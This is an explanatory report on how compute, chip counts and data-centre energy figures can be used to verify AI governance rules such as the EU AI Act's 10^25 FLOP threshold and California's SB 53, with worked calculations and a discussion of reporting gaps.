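# Measuring AI Compute, Energy and Hardware Use to Verify Governance Agreements

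## What resource indicators measure and what makes one clear

Training an advanced AI model takes a large supply of electricity and thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Several laws and draft treaties therefore impose duties or bans based on how much computation goes into a model or how many chips an owner holds. Verification means checking whether parties comply with such rules. A resource indicator is any measurable quantity, such as a chip count, a meter reading or a total of arithmetic operations, that serves as evidence of whether a party is complying.

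Suppose two states agree that neither will train a model with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations without telling the other first. (The European Union's AI Act uses the same threshold to trigger extra duties.) Both states have data centres full of AI chips, most of which do lawful work such as answering customers' questions, and neither state will hand over its models or code. To check that the other complies, each state could count chips, track new ones from the factory, read power meters, look for large buildings from above, or request a sample of the declared work and rerun it. Each of these methods catches only some violations.

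### Why compute, when models, data and code are hard to inspect

A treaty could instead name the thing it is meant to prevent, such as a model with a dangerous ability, but it is hard to show another party that no such model exists. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a June 2025 brief from the UN Scientific Advisory Board, judges current techniques for reading a model's inner workings inadequate for proving anything reliably to an outsider. It considers computing power, or compute, far more promising for five reasons. Frontier AI needs huge amounts of compute, which can be quantified, and large clusters of chips are detectable. Their owners can exclude others from using them, which ties verification to enforcement. Compute is also concentrated, since a few companies hold most of it and Taiwan's TSMC alone makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

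*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares compute with data, algorithms, skilled people and finished models on four properties: detectability, excludability, quantifiability and concentration of supply. Only compute rates high on all four, mainly because chips are physical objects. A chip sits in one place and does one party's work at a time, whereas anyone with a copy of a file can make another almost for free. This makes information hard to restrict. In the 1970s, for example, the United States government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm.

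In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) preferred accounting for chips to accounting for electricity. Both are physical, but electricity has so many other uses that a full account of it would intrude on everything else a country does. Power readings are still useful as a cross-check on the chip accounting.

The high ratings are the judgement of Sastry and colleagues, and "quantifiable" covers two different claims. Counting chips and looking up their speed is easy, but establishing how much computation they performed, and for what purpose, is harder. Sastry and colleagues note that methods for measuring training compute are not fully standardised. Much of the difficulty with resource indicators comes from the difference between what a party's chips could compute and what they did compute.

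### The units

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a single multiplication. The size of a training run is its total in FLOP, so a limit on that size is set in FLOP. FLOP is easily confused with FLOP/s, or operations per second, which measures the speed of a chip or a cluster of chips. A limit on how much hardware a party may hold is set in FLOP/s. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) connects the two units with an example. Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip, has a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s, so at that speed it performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.

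That example assumes that the chip works at its top speed all week, and real jobs fall well short, because chips wait for data and for each other. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a job achieves. At 40% the same A100 does about 7.5 × 10^19 FLOP in its week. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives the general formula, which a cloud company could apply to each of its customers:

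Compute (FLOP) = peak FLOP/s × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Three of the four terms come from records. A datasheet gives the chip's peak performance, and billing records give the number of chips and the seconds they were used, usually combined as GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour). Utilisation is less certain. If nobody has measured it, under the paper's proposal the provider could assume a default value or infer compute from power consumption.

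Chips differ in speed, so the number of chips alone is a poor measure of computing power. The usual solution is to convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, named after Nvidia's H100, for some years the most widely used AI chip. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 comes to about 2.3, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Chips can do more operations per second at lower precision, where each number takes fewer bits. If a chip gains more or less speed from this than the H100 does, its H100-equivalent depends on the number format used.

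Power is also a rate. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a data centre that draws 10 MW for an hour uses 10 megawatt-hours (MWh) of energy. A thousand megawatt-hours make a gigawatt-hour (GWh).

Training makes or changes a model, and inference runs a finished one. Most AI compute goes to inference. Sastry and colleagues cite estimates from 2021 and 2022 in which Amazon's cloud division put inference at 90% of its workload and Google put it at 60% of the energy it used for machine learning. So a large, busy data centre is not by itself evidence of a large training run.

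### From chips to power to FLOP

Take a cluster of 10,000 H100s. NVIDIA (2024) rates the faster version of the chip at 2,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, with a footnote that halves the figure for work without sparsity, a shortcut that skips zeros. This leaves 10^15 FLOP/s per chip. At 40% utilisation, a round assumption for large training runs, the cluster delivers

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 FLOP/s

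and a run of 10^25 FLOP takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

The datasheet lists a maximum of 700 watts per chip, or 7 MW for 10,000 chips alone. Sastry and colleagues put a server with eight H100s at 10.2 kilowatts, which brings the total for 10,000 chips to nearly 13 MW before networking, storage and cooling. A round figure of 10 MW, or one kilowatt per chip, lies between the two. Over the 29-day run, that comes to about 7 GWh. At one kilowatt per chip, each GPU-hour uses one kilowatt-hour, so the run takes about 7 million GPU-hours.

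How far can one trust the 7 GWh? The table changes one assumption at a time for the same 10,000 chips.

| Assumption | Speed delivered (FLOP/s) | Days to 10^25 FLOP | Energy (GWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case: 16-bit, 40% utilisation, 1 kW per chip | 4 × 10^18 | 29 | 6.9 |
| 30% utilisation | 3 × 10^18 | 39 | 9.3 |
| 50% utilisation | 5 × 10^18 | 23 | 5.6 |
| 0.7 kW per chip (chip alone) | 4 × 10^18 | 29 | 4.9 |
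| 1.275 kW per chip (server at full rating) | 4 × 10^18 | 29 | 8.9 |
| 8-bit arithmetic, 40% of the 8-bit peak | 8 × 10^18 | 14 | 3.5 |

A verifier would have to run the calculation backwards, from energy to compute. In this example, she reads 7 GWh off a meter and knows that the chips are H100s doing 16-bit training. If utilisation could be anywhere from 30% to 50%, and power anywhere from 0.7 to 1.275 kilowatts per chip, the run could have used between 6 × 10^24 and 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, a range that includes the limit of 10^25. The true range is probably somewhat narrower, since a chip that does more work tends to draw more power. This is a favourable case, because the operator is honest and the verifier knows the hardware.

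Newer hardware changes the conversion from compute to energy again. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put total AI compute sold by January 2026 at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, and The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported that this stock needs over 10 gigawatts. That is roughly 0.7 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At that rate, the 29-day run would need less than 5 GWh, though the comparison is rough because Epoch AI counts in 8-bit operations.

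An operator who wants to mislead the verifier can hide much more work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured the energy cost of arithmetic on A100 chips and found that one operation takes from about 0.8 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule, depending mostly on the number format. In the worst case, even a perfect power meter could fail to rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's full capacity in the declared format. The figure can exceed one because hidden work may run in a faster format. This is an upper bound, and nobody has shown that real hardware can reach it, but a schedule designed to evade the meter still hid at least 0.41 times that capacity. When the verifier has further powers, including the right to rerun the declared work under observed conditions, the bound falls as low as 0.059 times capacity. If the same fraction held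 for 10,000 H100s, the hidden work could still add up to 10^25 FLOP in a little over six months.

### Three questions for a verifier

Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking that declared uses of compute follow the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses. The second check requires both searching for hidden chips and monitoring new ones, so in practice a verifier has three questions to answer.

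The conversion also shows how much it would matter if the other party hid some of its chips. A thousand undeclared H100s, at the same 40% utilization, would need about 290 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, and a hundred would need almost eight years. A verifier can therefore tolerate some small hidden sites under a rule about large training runs, but not under every rule. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a violator who runs forbidden experiments on a small secret cluster, then uses the results in a large, seemingly lawful training run on monitored chips.

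A register of AI chips that is complete today will soon be out of date. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If growth were steady at that rate, chips less than a year old would make up 60% of all the capacity ever sold. New chips are easier to track as they leave the factory because few factories make them, but monitoring those factories doesn't show where the chips go afterwards, through resellers and across borders.

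A rule may allow inference and forbid large training runs, and the same chips can do both, so a verifier needs to know what the declared chips are doing. This is harder with modern clusters because they are so large that a forbidden run can be a small share of their computation. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s perform about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in a year, and a forbidden run of 10^25 FLOP would be 0.8% of that. A verifier who can account for 99% of the cluster's computation could still miss the violation.

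These questions rest on the distinction between a correct declaration, in which everything is true, and a complete one, which leaves nothing out. A state might declare 10,000 chips, describe their location and work truthfully, and keep another 10,000 in a building it never mentions. Inspectors could spend years at the declared site and find every line correct. Recomputation (rerunning a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match) provides evidence of correctness but no evidence about the second building. Satellite images and customs records can help show whether a declaration is complete, but they provide little evidence of what any chip computed.

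A party that means to cheat will choose the route with the weakest check, so the whole system is about as strong as its weakest part, as Baker and colleagues point out. If inspectors would catch a violation on declared chips 95 times in 100 but one in a hidden data centre only 20 times in 100, the system would catch a cheat who chooses the easier route only about 20 times in 100. A cheat might also do half the work at each kind of site, so that neither half is large enough to count as a violation. To address this, Baker and colleagues suggest setting the threshold for each check at half of the overall limit.

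### Five tests for a clear indicator

Heim and Koessler want any quantity used in a rule about AI to track risk, to be easy to measure and hard to circumvent, and to be open to outside checks that expose no trade secrets. Verification needs similar criteria, adjusted because the rule already exists and the other party may be lying. An indicator is clear to the extent that a verifier can measure it with known error and that it tracks what the rule covers, is hard to fake, reveals few secrets, and keeps its meaning as technology changes.

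A chip count that is accurate to within 10% is useful if the parties know the size of the error, because they can set the limit with a margin. But the error must also be small compared with the violation, which can be a demanding requirement, as the 0.8% above shows. For some indicators, nobody knows the error. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that data centres already meter their power but that power alone cannot separate AI training from other work such as climate simulation. When the paper appeared in April 2026, there was no published study of how often a power-based detector would raise a false alarm, and a state accused on the basis of power data would point this out.

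An indicator tracks the rule only if it changes when compliance changes. A chip count tracks a limit on chips, but it tracks a limit on training runs only loosely, because the same chips may serve customers all year. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) surveys draft treaties and shows that they set both kinds of limit, some in FLOP and some in FLOP/s. An indicator that suits one kind may be nearly useless for the other. Even a perfectly verified rule could be a poor one if it doesn't track danger. Heim and Koessler call training compute a very crude proxy for risk because every link between the two is loose: more compute tends to lower a model's error in training, lower error tends to bring more ability, and more ability tends to bring more risk.

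How hard an indicator is to fake depends on who controls the measurement. Heim and Koessler argue that developers cannot easily dodge a compute threshold, because with given methods a smaller training run yields a weaker model. This applies to the compute a developer actually uses, but the developer can still easily misreport that figure on a form. Kimpson and colleagues observe that counters built into a chip are little better when the operator controls the chip, so they study meters outside it. An indicator is hard to fake when faking it means giving up some of the benefit of breaking the rule, for instance by leaving chips idle or actually doing the declared work.

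More accurate measurements can reveal more confidential information. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a "transparency-security tradeoff" and warns that even a data centre's location or capacity might reveal strategic information. Baker and colleagues worry more about declarations of use, which may contain a company's models and methods, than about declarations of ownership. They note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. How much a measurement reveals also depends on its detail. A monthly electricity total reveals little, but it is also weak evidence. Very fine readings can reveal much more. Kimpson and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers recovered a model's architecture from the magnetic field around a chip.

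Finally, an agreement may have to last for decades, while the technology changes quickly. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers had doubled every nine months. Limits on chip counts become outdated fastest. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI, the chip company Broadcom increased its shipments of Google's TPUs by about 65% in units, while the computing power shipped doubled. Limits in megawatts also become outdated, because each generation of chips performs more operations per joule. A limit in total FLOP holds up better as hardware changes, because it counts operations regardless of the chip, but it doesn't account for better methods. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can help a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, although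 the fine-tuning among them usually adds only about 1% to the total compute. Two models on the same side of a 10^25 FLOP threshold may therefore have very different capabilities, and measuring chips or electricity will not reveal the difference.

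## Training-compute thresholds in European and American law

In Europe and the United States, a company that trains a model using more than a set total of floating-point operations (FLOP) has legal duties that smaller developers do not have. In the European Union, it must also report the total to the regulator. The company counts the operations itself, so whether a model crosses the threshold can depend on which operations the company has to include.

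### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The provider (the company that develops such a model and puts it on the EU market) must evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Because capabilities are hard to define in a statute, the Act presumes that a model has them if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, which helps to decide whether a model is general-purpose. The guidelines do not bind providers, but they set out the interpretation of the Act that the Commission will enforce.

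A provider whose model crosses 10^25 FLOP of training compute has to notify the European Commission within two weeks. Under the Commission's *Article 52* (official text as of July 2026), the two weeks start as soon as the provider knows that the model will cross the threshold. Large training runs take planning, so the Commission expects providers to estimate the compute before the main run begins. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider has to keep tracking the total. The notification gives the compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and describes how the provider arrived at it. A provider that fails to notify risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

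A provider can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model, despite the compute used, is less capable than the most advanced models, but it bears the burden of proof. Its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot rebut the presumption by pointing to good safeguards, because the Commission considers that a well-guarded model still poses the risk. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

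Only the Commission can enforce these duties. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that its powers to evaluate models and fine providers took effect on 2 August 2026. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the Commission's AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical talks with companies and expects to use formal powers when talks fail. Under the guidelines, notifying providers are asked for a compute estimate and the method used to produce it, but not for the logs an outsider would need to repeat the calculation.

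The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), better known as SB 53, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Every developer above the threshold must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Developers whose annual revenue also exceeds $500 million must publish a safety framework and send the same office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

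California does not require a developer to state its FLOP figure in any document. The developer works out privately whether it has passed 10^26, and files nothing if it decides it has not. The state may be most likely to learn of a wrong count through the law's whistleblower protections, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists among the law's main elements.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought it close to California's law, with the same compute threshold of 10^26 operations and the same $500 million revenue test. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois' SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028. If the audit covers training compute, an auditor with access to a developer's records could check the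 compute figure as well as the safety documents.

### Counting from the model and from the hardware

The Commission accepts any method that is, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30%, and describes two. One works from the model:

Compute (FLOP) ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

One method estimates training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments it trains on, counting repeats. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, occur while the model makes its prediction, and about four more are needed to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. The other method, the hardware formula, is chips × time × peak speed × utilisation.

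Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is an old model by now, but Meta published enough about it to try both. It has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Austria's regulator RTR gives the same figure, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. For the hardware count, Meta reported 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100 chips and a utilisation of 38% to 43%. With 3,600 seconds in an hour, a peak speed of 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second and a utilisation of 40%, the sum is

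(30.84 × 10^6) × 3,600 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.40 = 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP

The second estimate is about 16% higher. The two would agree at a utilisation of 34.5%, and the average over the whole run may have been lower than Meta's figure. Meta measured utilisation while the run was going well, but GPU-hours also accumulate when a chip fails and the job has to restart. Meta counted 466 interruptions in one 54-day stretch and put its effective training time at just over 90%. The short formula's answer is also too low, because it omits the computation that relates each token to earlier ones, which adds a few percent for a model of this shape. Those two corrections would close most of the gap. The GPU-hours may also include later stages of training that the 15.6 trillion tokens do not.

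Either way, the model is far above the European threshold and well below California's, so it is presumed to carry systemic risk under EU law but is not a frontier model under California law. Meta still has time to comply with the EU rules, because providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

Utilisation is again the least certain term in the calculation. The Commission assumes 50% in its worked examples, which gives 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP when applied to Meta's GPU-hours. Even with a 30% margin, the lower end of that estimate is just above 3.8 × 10^25. The choice of utilisation rate makes no legal difference for Llama, since both figures exceed 10^25, but it could for a model near the threshold. A provider that estimates 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP has no duty to notify, yet with an error of 30% the true total could be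 10^25.

The short formula suits "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, so a count based on the full number would be 18 times too high. Number formats cause less trouble, because the Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. However, the AI Act mentions only floating-point operations, while California's definition also covers integer operations. A developer might try to stay under the AI Act's threshold by training with integer arithmetic.

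Having two methods helps a verifier because they draw on different records. Parameter and token counts are trade secrets that only the developer knows, but chip-hours are also recorded by whoever bills for them. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* that cloud companies already hold enough non-confidential data to estimate how much compute a customer's job used, and probably to tell whether it was a large training run. A regulator could then compare the cloud company's figure with the developer's. This works less well for the companies that matter most. As Heim and colleagues acknowledge, several leading developers run their own data centres or have exclusive partnerships with firms that do, so the second record may belong to the developer itself or to a close ally.

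### What belongs in the total

Both formulas assume agreement on which work to count. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) suspect that developers will arrange their work to keep the official total low. Their first principle is that a developer should count all the technical work it spends on a model, whether or not that work leads directly to the final version. They criticise guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that would count only end-to-end training and leave out discarded branches. The Commission's guidelines, published a few months later, took a position between the two.

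| Compute spent on | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Private synthetic data, including samples thrown away | Counts | Counts |
| Training the teacher model used in distillation | Does not count | Counts |
| Another developer's open model, used as a starting point | Counts | Does not count |
| Experiments and dropped versions | Does not count if they yielded only lessons for the staff | Counts |
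| Training a model to refuse criminal requests | Counts | Does not count |
| Recalculating intermediate values to save memory | Does not count | Counts |

Synthetic data is text or other material that a model generates for training. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the Commission wants the compute for all 100 counted. Suppose the same model generates the samples and trains on them. Generation takes two operations per parameter per token, so each token kept requires 20 operations per parameter for generation, plus the usual six for training. A provider that applied the short formula to the kept tokens alone would report less than a quarter of the true amount. Reinforcement learning raises the same difficulty. A model makes many attempts at a task and training favours the ones that score well, so much of the compute goes into attempts that the token count may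 never include.

Distillation is the largest loophole. A big "teacher" model produces material from which a smaller "student" learns, and the student picks up much of the teacher's ability. For example, a teacher with a trillion parameters might need 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train and another 2 × 10^24 to write a trillion tokens of private training data. A student with 70 billion parameters, training on 10 trillion tokens that include this data, would need 4.2 × 10^24. Under the Commission's guidelines the student's total is 6.2 × 10^24, below the threshold of 10^25. Under the first principle of Casper and colleagues, the total includes the teacher's training and is nine times as large. The teacher would itself be subject to the Act if its developer sold it, and perhaps even if the developer kept it in-house, as Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*. But the student,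 the model customers would use, would not be presumed to pose systemic risk.

Casper and colleagues use DeepSeek-V3 as a real example. DeepSeek reported direct development costs of under $6 million, which excluded the cost of R1, the stronger model from which V3 learned. Their rule is hard to apply here because DeepSeek had built R1 on V3's base model, so someone would have to decide which parts of the development work count toward which model. The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 handled distillation more simply, by covering any model distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost of more than $5 million.

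Reused models cause the opposite disagreement. Casper and colleagues would exempt the compute behind an open model that a developer downloads for free, arguing that the model's history is often impossible to trace and that everyone else has it too. They would still count that compute if the developer had released the model itself recently, for example within the past six months, since otherwise it could publish a half-finished model and restart its count from zero. The Commission includes the inherited compute but applies a separate test to companies that modify other people's models. Such a company becomes a provider only if its modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains. A third of Llama 3.1 405B's total is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so a company could use more compute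 than the systemic-risk threshold to modify Llama without becoming the provider of the modified model.

A simpler way to understate training compute is to leave out discarded runs. A developer could train three candidate models at 6 × 10^24 FLOP each, release the best, and report only the compute used for that one. Casper and colleagues would count all three runs, for a total of 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

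The paper argues persuasively that narrow rules invite gaming, but broad rules make the number harder to check. A log showing that a cluster ran for a month cannot show which of next year's models the experiments were for, and the paper concedes that some grey areas will remain. It proposes an itemised report that an auditor can examine, with a justification for every estimate and exemption. The report would also cover safety work, which the paper would exempt only where it does nothing to improve the model's abilities. The EU requires a much less detailed version, a two-figure estimate with a description of the method, and California requires nothing similar.

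They also want separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which would trigger the rules, because a developer can substitute one for the other, for instance by paying people to write data that a machine could have generated. California's heavier duties, by contrast, apply only to a developer that passes both the compute and revenue thresholds, so a young company with ample investment but little revenue avoids them however large its model.

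### Does more training compute still mean a more capable model?

Even a perfect count of training compute would not settle how capable a model is. The legal presumption dates from a time when the surest way to improve a model was to train it with more compute. Reasoning models have weakened the link between training compute and capability. They work through a problem at length before answering, and longer reasoning tends to produce better answers from the same parameters. A model that writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning instead of 1,000 uses about a hundred times as much compute per answer, but its training compute does not change.

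Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap*, gives DeepSeek-R1 as the clearest example. Its training took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a third of the EU's threshold, yet it matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1, then one of the strongest models available. He also cites a finding that smaller models with extended reasoning can beat models 14 times their size at standard settings. *The Inference Gap* is a conference poster that collects other people's results, and scores on reasoning tests are only indirect evidence of dangerous abilities. Still, R1 shows that the presumption can miss a frontier model. He proposes that providers declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can select and run safety tests at that setting. This declaration would be fairly easy to check where the provider runs the model on its own servers, but of little use once anyone can download the model.

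Reinforcement learning counts towards the total under both the guidelines and SB 53, but it can produce a better model with less total compute. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. It judged that OpenAI gained more from extra reinforcement learning on a smaller model than it would have from another very large first stage of training. Epoch AI relied on outside estimates because OpenAI published neither figure, and it expected later models to use more compute again. If Epoch AI was right, a threshold set between the two models' totals would have covered GPT-4.5 but not the newer, stronger GPT-5.

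The fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance may matter most for these thresholds, although it is the slowest change. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that this requirement had been halving about every eight months for language models. If that rate has held, performance that took 10^25 FLOP when EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023 now takes about 5 × 10^23. The extrapolation is rough, but even at half the speed the figure would be around 2 × 10^24.

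As hardware has become cheaper and clusters larger, more developers have crossed the threshold with models that are far from the frontier. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably cross 10^25 within months and that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and national governments had asked for one. The Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review of the threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). MLex reported in 2025 that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare local companies the regulatory burden. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation.

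Raising the threshold would exempt the mediocre models that now exceed it, but it would also exempt more efficient models, some of which it already misses. No single value can fix both problems. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, objects to the one-dimensional measure itself, which it regards as a departure from the Act's original, technology-neutral design.

### The threshold as a first filter

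Heim and Koessler accept much of this. They argue that regulators should use a compute threshold as a first filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny, and should not use compute alone to decide what safeguards a model needs. Evaluations of the finished model are a better basis for that decision, but they come late, are expensive, and require someone to choose which models to evaluate. Compute can be estimated for every model before training starts, at almost no cost. The filter can be imprecise because it only selects models for further review.

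This answers half of the objection. When the filter catches a harmless model, a second stage can release it, as the AI Act does by letting the provider contest the presumption. The error then results in some paperwork and perhaps a few months of unnecessary duties. A dangerous model that the filter misses gets no further review unless the law provides for one. The AI Act lets the Commission designate models below the threshold, but the Commission must first learn that such a model exists and is unusually capable. That is easy enough for a famous model like R1, and much harder for one that its developer uses only in-house. SB 53 has no equivalent power, so a model below 10^26 operations is outside its frontier duties whatever it can do. A state agency must recommend updates to the definitions each year from 2027, but the legislature would have to adopt them.

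The filter argument also implies that, if false alarms are easier to correct than misses, the threshold should be low and models flagged unnecessarily should be easy to exempt. France and Germany are pressing for a higher threshold, and the American states began at ten times the European figure. A low threshold requires a regulator with enough staff to process many notifications and exempt most of the models quickly.

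## Energy reports from data centres

Developers calculate their own training compute, and regulators have few outside figures to compare with the result. Electricity use could provide one, because most of the power that data centres buy or generate is metered, and the European Union already requires operators to report the total each year. Verification would be a new use for these figures. The EU wants them to improve energy efficiency, and American officials want similar data to plan the grid.

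### What European operators report

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive creates the reporting duty, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) sets out the details. The duty applies to data centres whose computing equipment has a combined power rating of at least 500 kilowatts, enough for about 500 H100s. Operators must submit a separate return for each site to a European database by 15 May each year, covering the previous calendar year.

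The two figures that matter most for AI are the site's total energy use and the energy that reaches its computing equipment. The operator measures the total where power enters the site and includes power from its own generators. It also reports installed power, floor space, water, waste heat, renewable energy and data traffic. The only indicator that measures computing capacity directly is a benchmark score for the site's servers. The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), which outside consultants prepared, says this score may not capture servers built around GPUs, the chips that do most AI work.

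The Commission and the national government can see each site's figures but must keep them confidential. The public sees only national and EU-wide totals and averages. A draft regulation of July 2026 would give each site a public label from August 2027, graded A to G for its use of energy and water. According to Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), the draft still needed approval from member states and the European Parliament. The draft would also have the Commission consider, by the end of 2028, whether part of the data should be audited. The current regulation requires operators to keep records of their meters for ten years but does not provide for anyone to inspect them.

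The reports also arrive late. If a developer trains a model in January 2026, the electricity it used appears in a report due in May 2027, long after the AI Act's two-week deadline for notifying the Commission.

### Missing and implausible returns

In the first round, 770 of an estimated 2,199 data centres (35%) reported, and six member states supplied no usable data. Ireland's returns covered 18 of an estimated 123 sites. These shares are rough because no country could give the consultants a full count of its data centres, and some of the 2,199 may be too small to be required to report. An authority without a list of sites cannot tell which operators have failed to report.

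The consultants judged 76.8% of the returns reliable, based on whether the numbers were plausible. In one check, they calculated how many hours each site would have had to run at full load to use the energy it reported. They flagged 183 returns, many of which gave results below 50 hours or above 8,760, the number of hours in a year. The average site reported 17 MW of installed computing equipment, which would use about 150 GWh in a year at full load, but its total energy use was only 20 GWh. Some operators may have entered installed power in the wrong unit.

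Large sites seem especially likely to leave out their energy use. The Netherlands publishes more of its data than any other member state, and Uptime Institute's *Incomplete data threatens effectiveness of EED* (2025) examined the country's second round of returns, from 104 sites. The 27% of sites that left out their total and computing energy accounted for 48% of the reported floor space, so on average they were about two and a half times as large as the sites that reported it. A forbidden training run would most likely take place at a large site.

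Uptime Institute (2025), a research and certification firm for data centres, found in an earlier briefing that Microsoft and Google had submitted incomplete or incorrect forms for their own Dutch sites. Another operator had combined nine data centres in a single form, making it impossible to tell how much energy each one used.

### Energy figures under the AI Act

The AI Act's documentation requirements apply to models rather than data centres. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, which the Commission's AI Office can request. *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) cites legal analysts who read this duty as covering the model's known or estimated energy consumption. A voluntary code of practice also calls for providers to report the energy used in training.

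A metered figure for a model's energy consumption could be a useful cross-check on the compute figure. But the Act allows a provider that doesn't know this figure to estimate it from the computing resources used. In that case the energy and compute figures will agree even if both are wrong.

If the documentation names the data centre, the AI Office could at least compare the two reports. A site that used 5 GWh in a year cannot have hosted a training run that used 7 GWh in that year. The AI Office is part of the Commission, which has access to every site's figures under the energy regulation, though the regulation doesn't mention this use.

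### American surveys

The United States is still testing its survey questions. In March 2026, the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, began three voluntary pilot surveys in Texas, Washington state, and the area around Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. The agency identified 196 companies and planned to ask each about at least one data centre (EIA, 2026). Topics include energy sources, electricity consumption and servers. A sample like this can support national estimates, but it cannot show that any particular company has declared all its sites.

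Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley had asked for a mandatory survey, and the agency agreed in April to develop one, as the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) announced. The pilots were due to finish by the end of September, according to the Institute for Energy Research. The agency must then consult the public on the mandatory survey, so the first compulsory responses are unlikely before 2027.

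### Power usage effectiveness

The best-known measure of a data centre's efficiency is power usage effectiveness, or PUE:

PUE = total site energy ÷ energy used by computing equipment

A site that draws 10 MW and delivers 8 MW to its computing equipment has a PUE of 1.25. The other 2 MW goes to cooling, lighting and losses in the electrical system. The lowest possible PUE is 1.0. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/…* (2026), an earlier version of the labelling draft, puts the European average at about 1.6.

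PUE indicates what share of a data centre's energy reaches the computing equipment, but not what the equipment computes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Measuring and Standardizing AI’s Energy and Environmental Footprint to Accurately Access Impacts* compares it to measuring how much of a car's fuel reaches the engine without measuring how far the car goes. A site that trains a banned model and a site that streams films can have the same PUE. Servers that are switched on but idle still count as computing equipment.

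### The most a site could have computed

Suppose that a 10 MW site runs at full load all year. It uses

10 MW × 8,760 hours = 87.6 GWh

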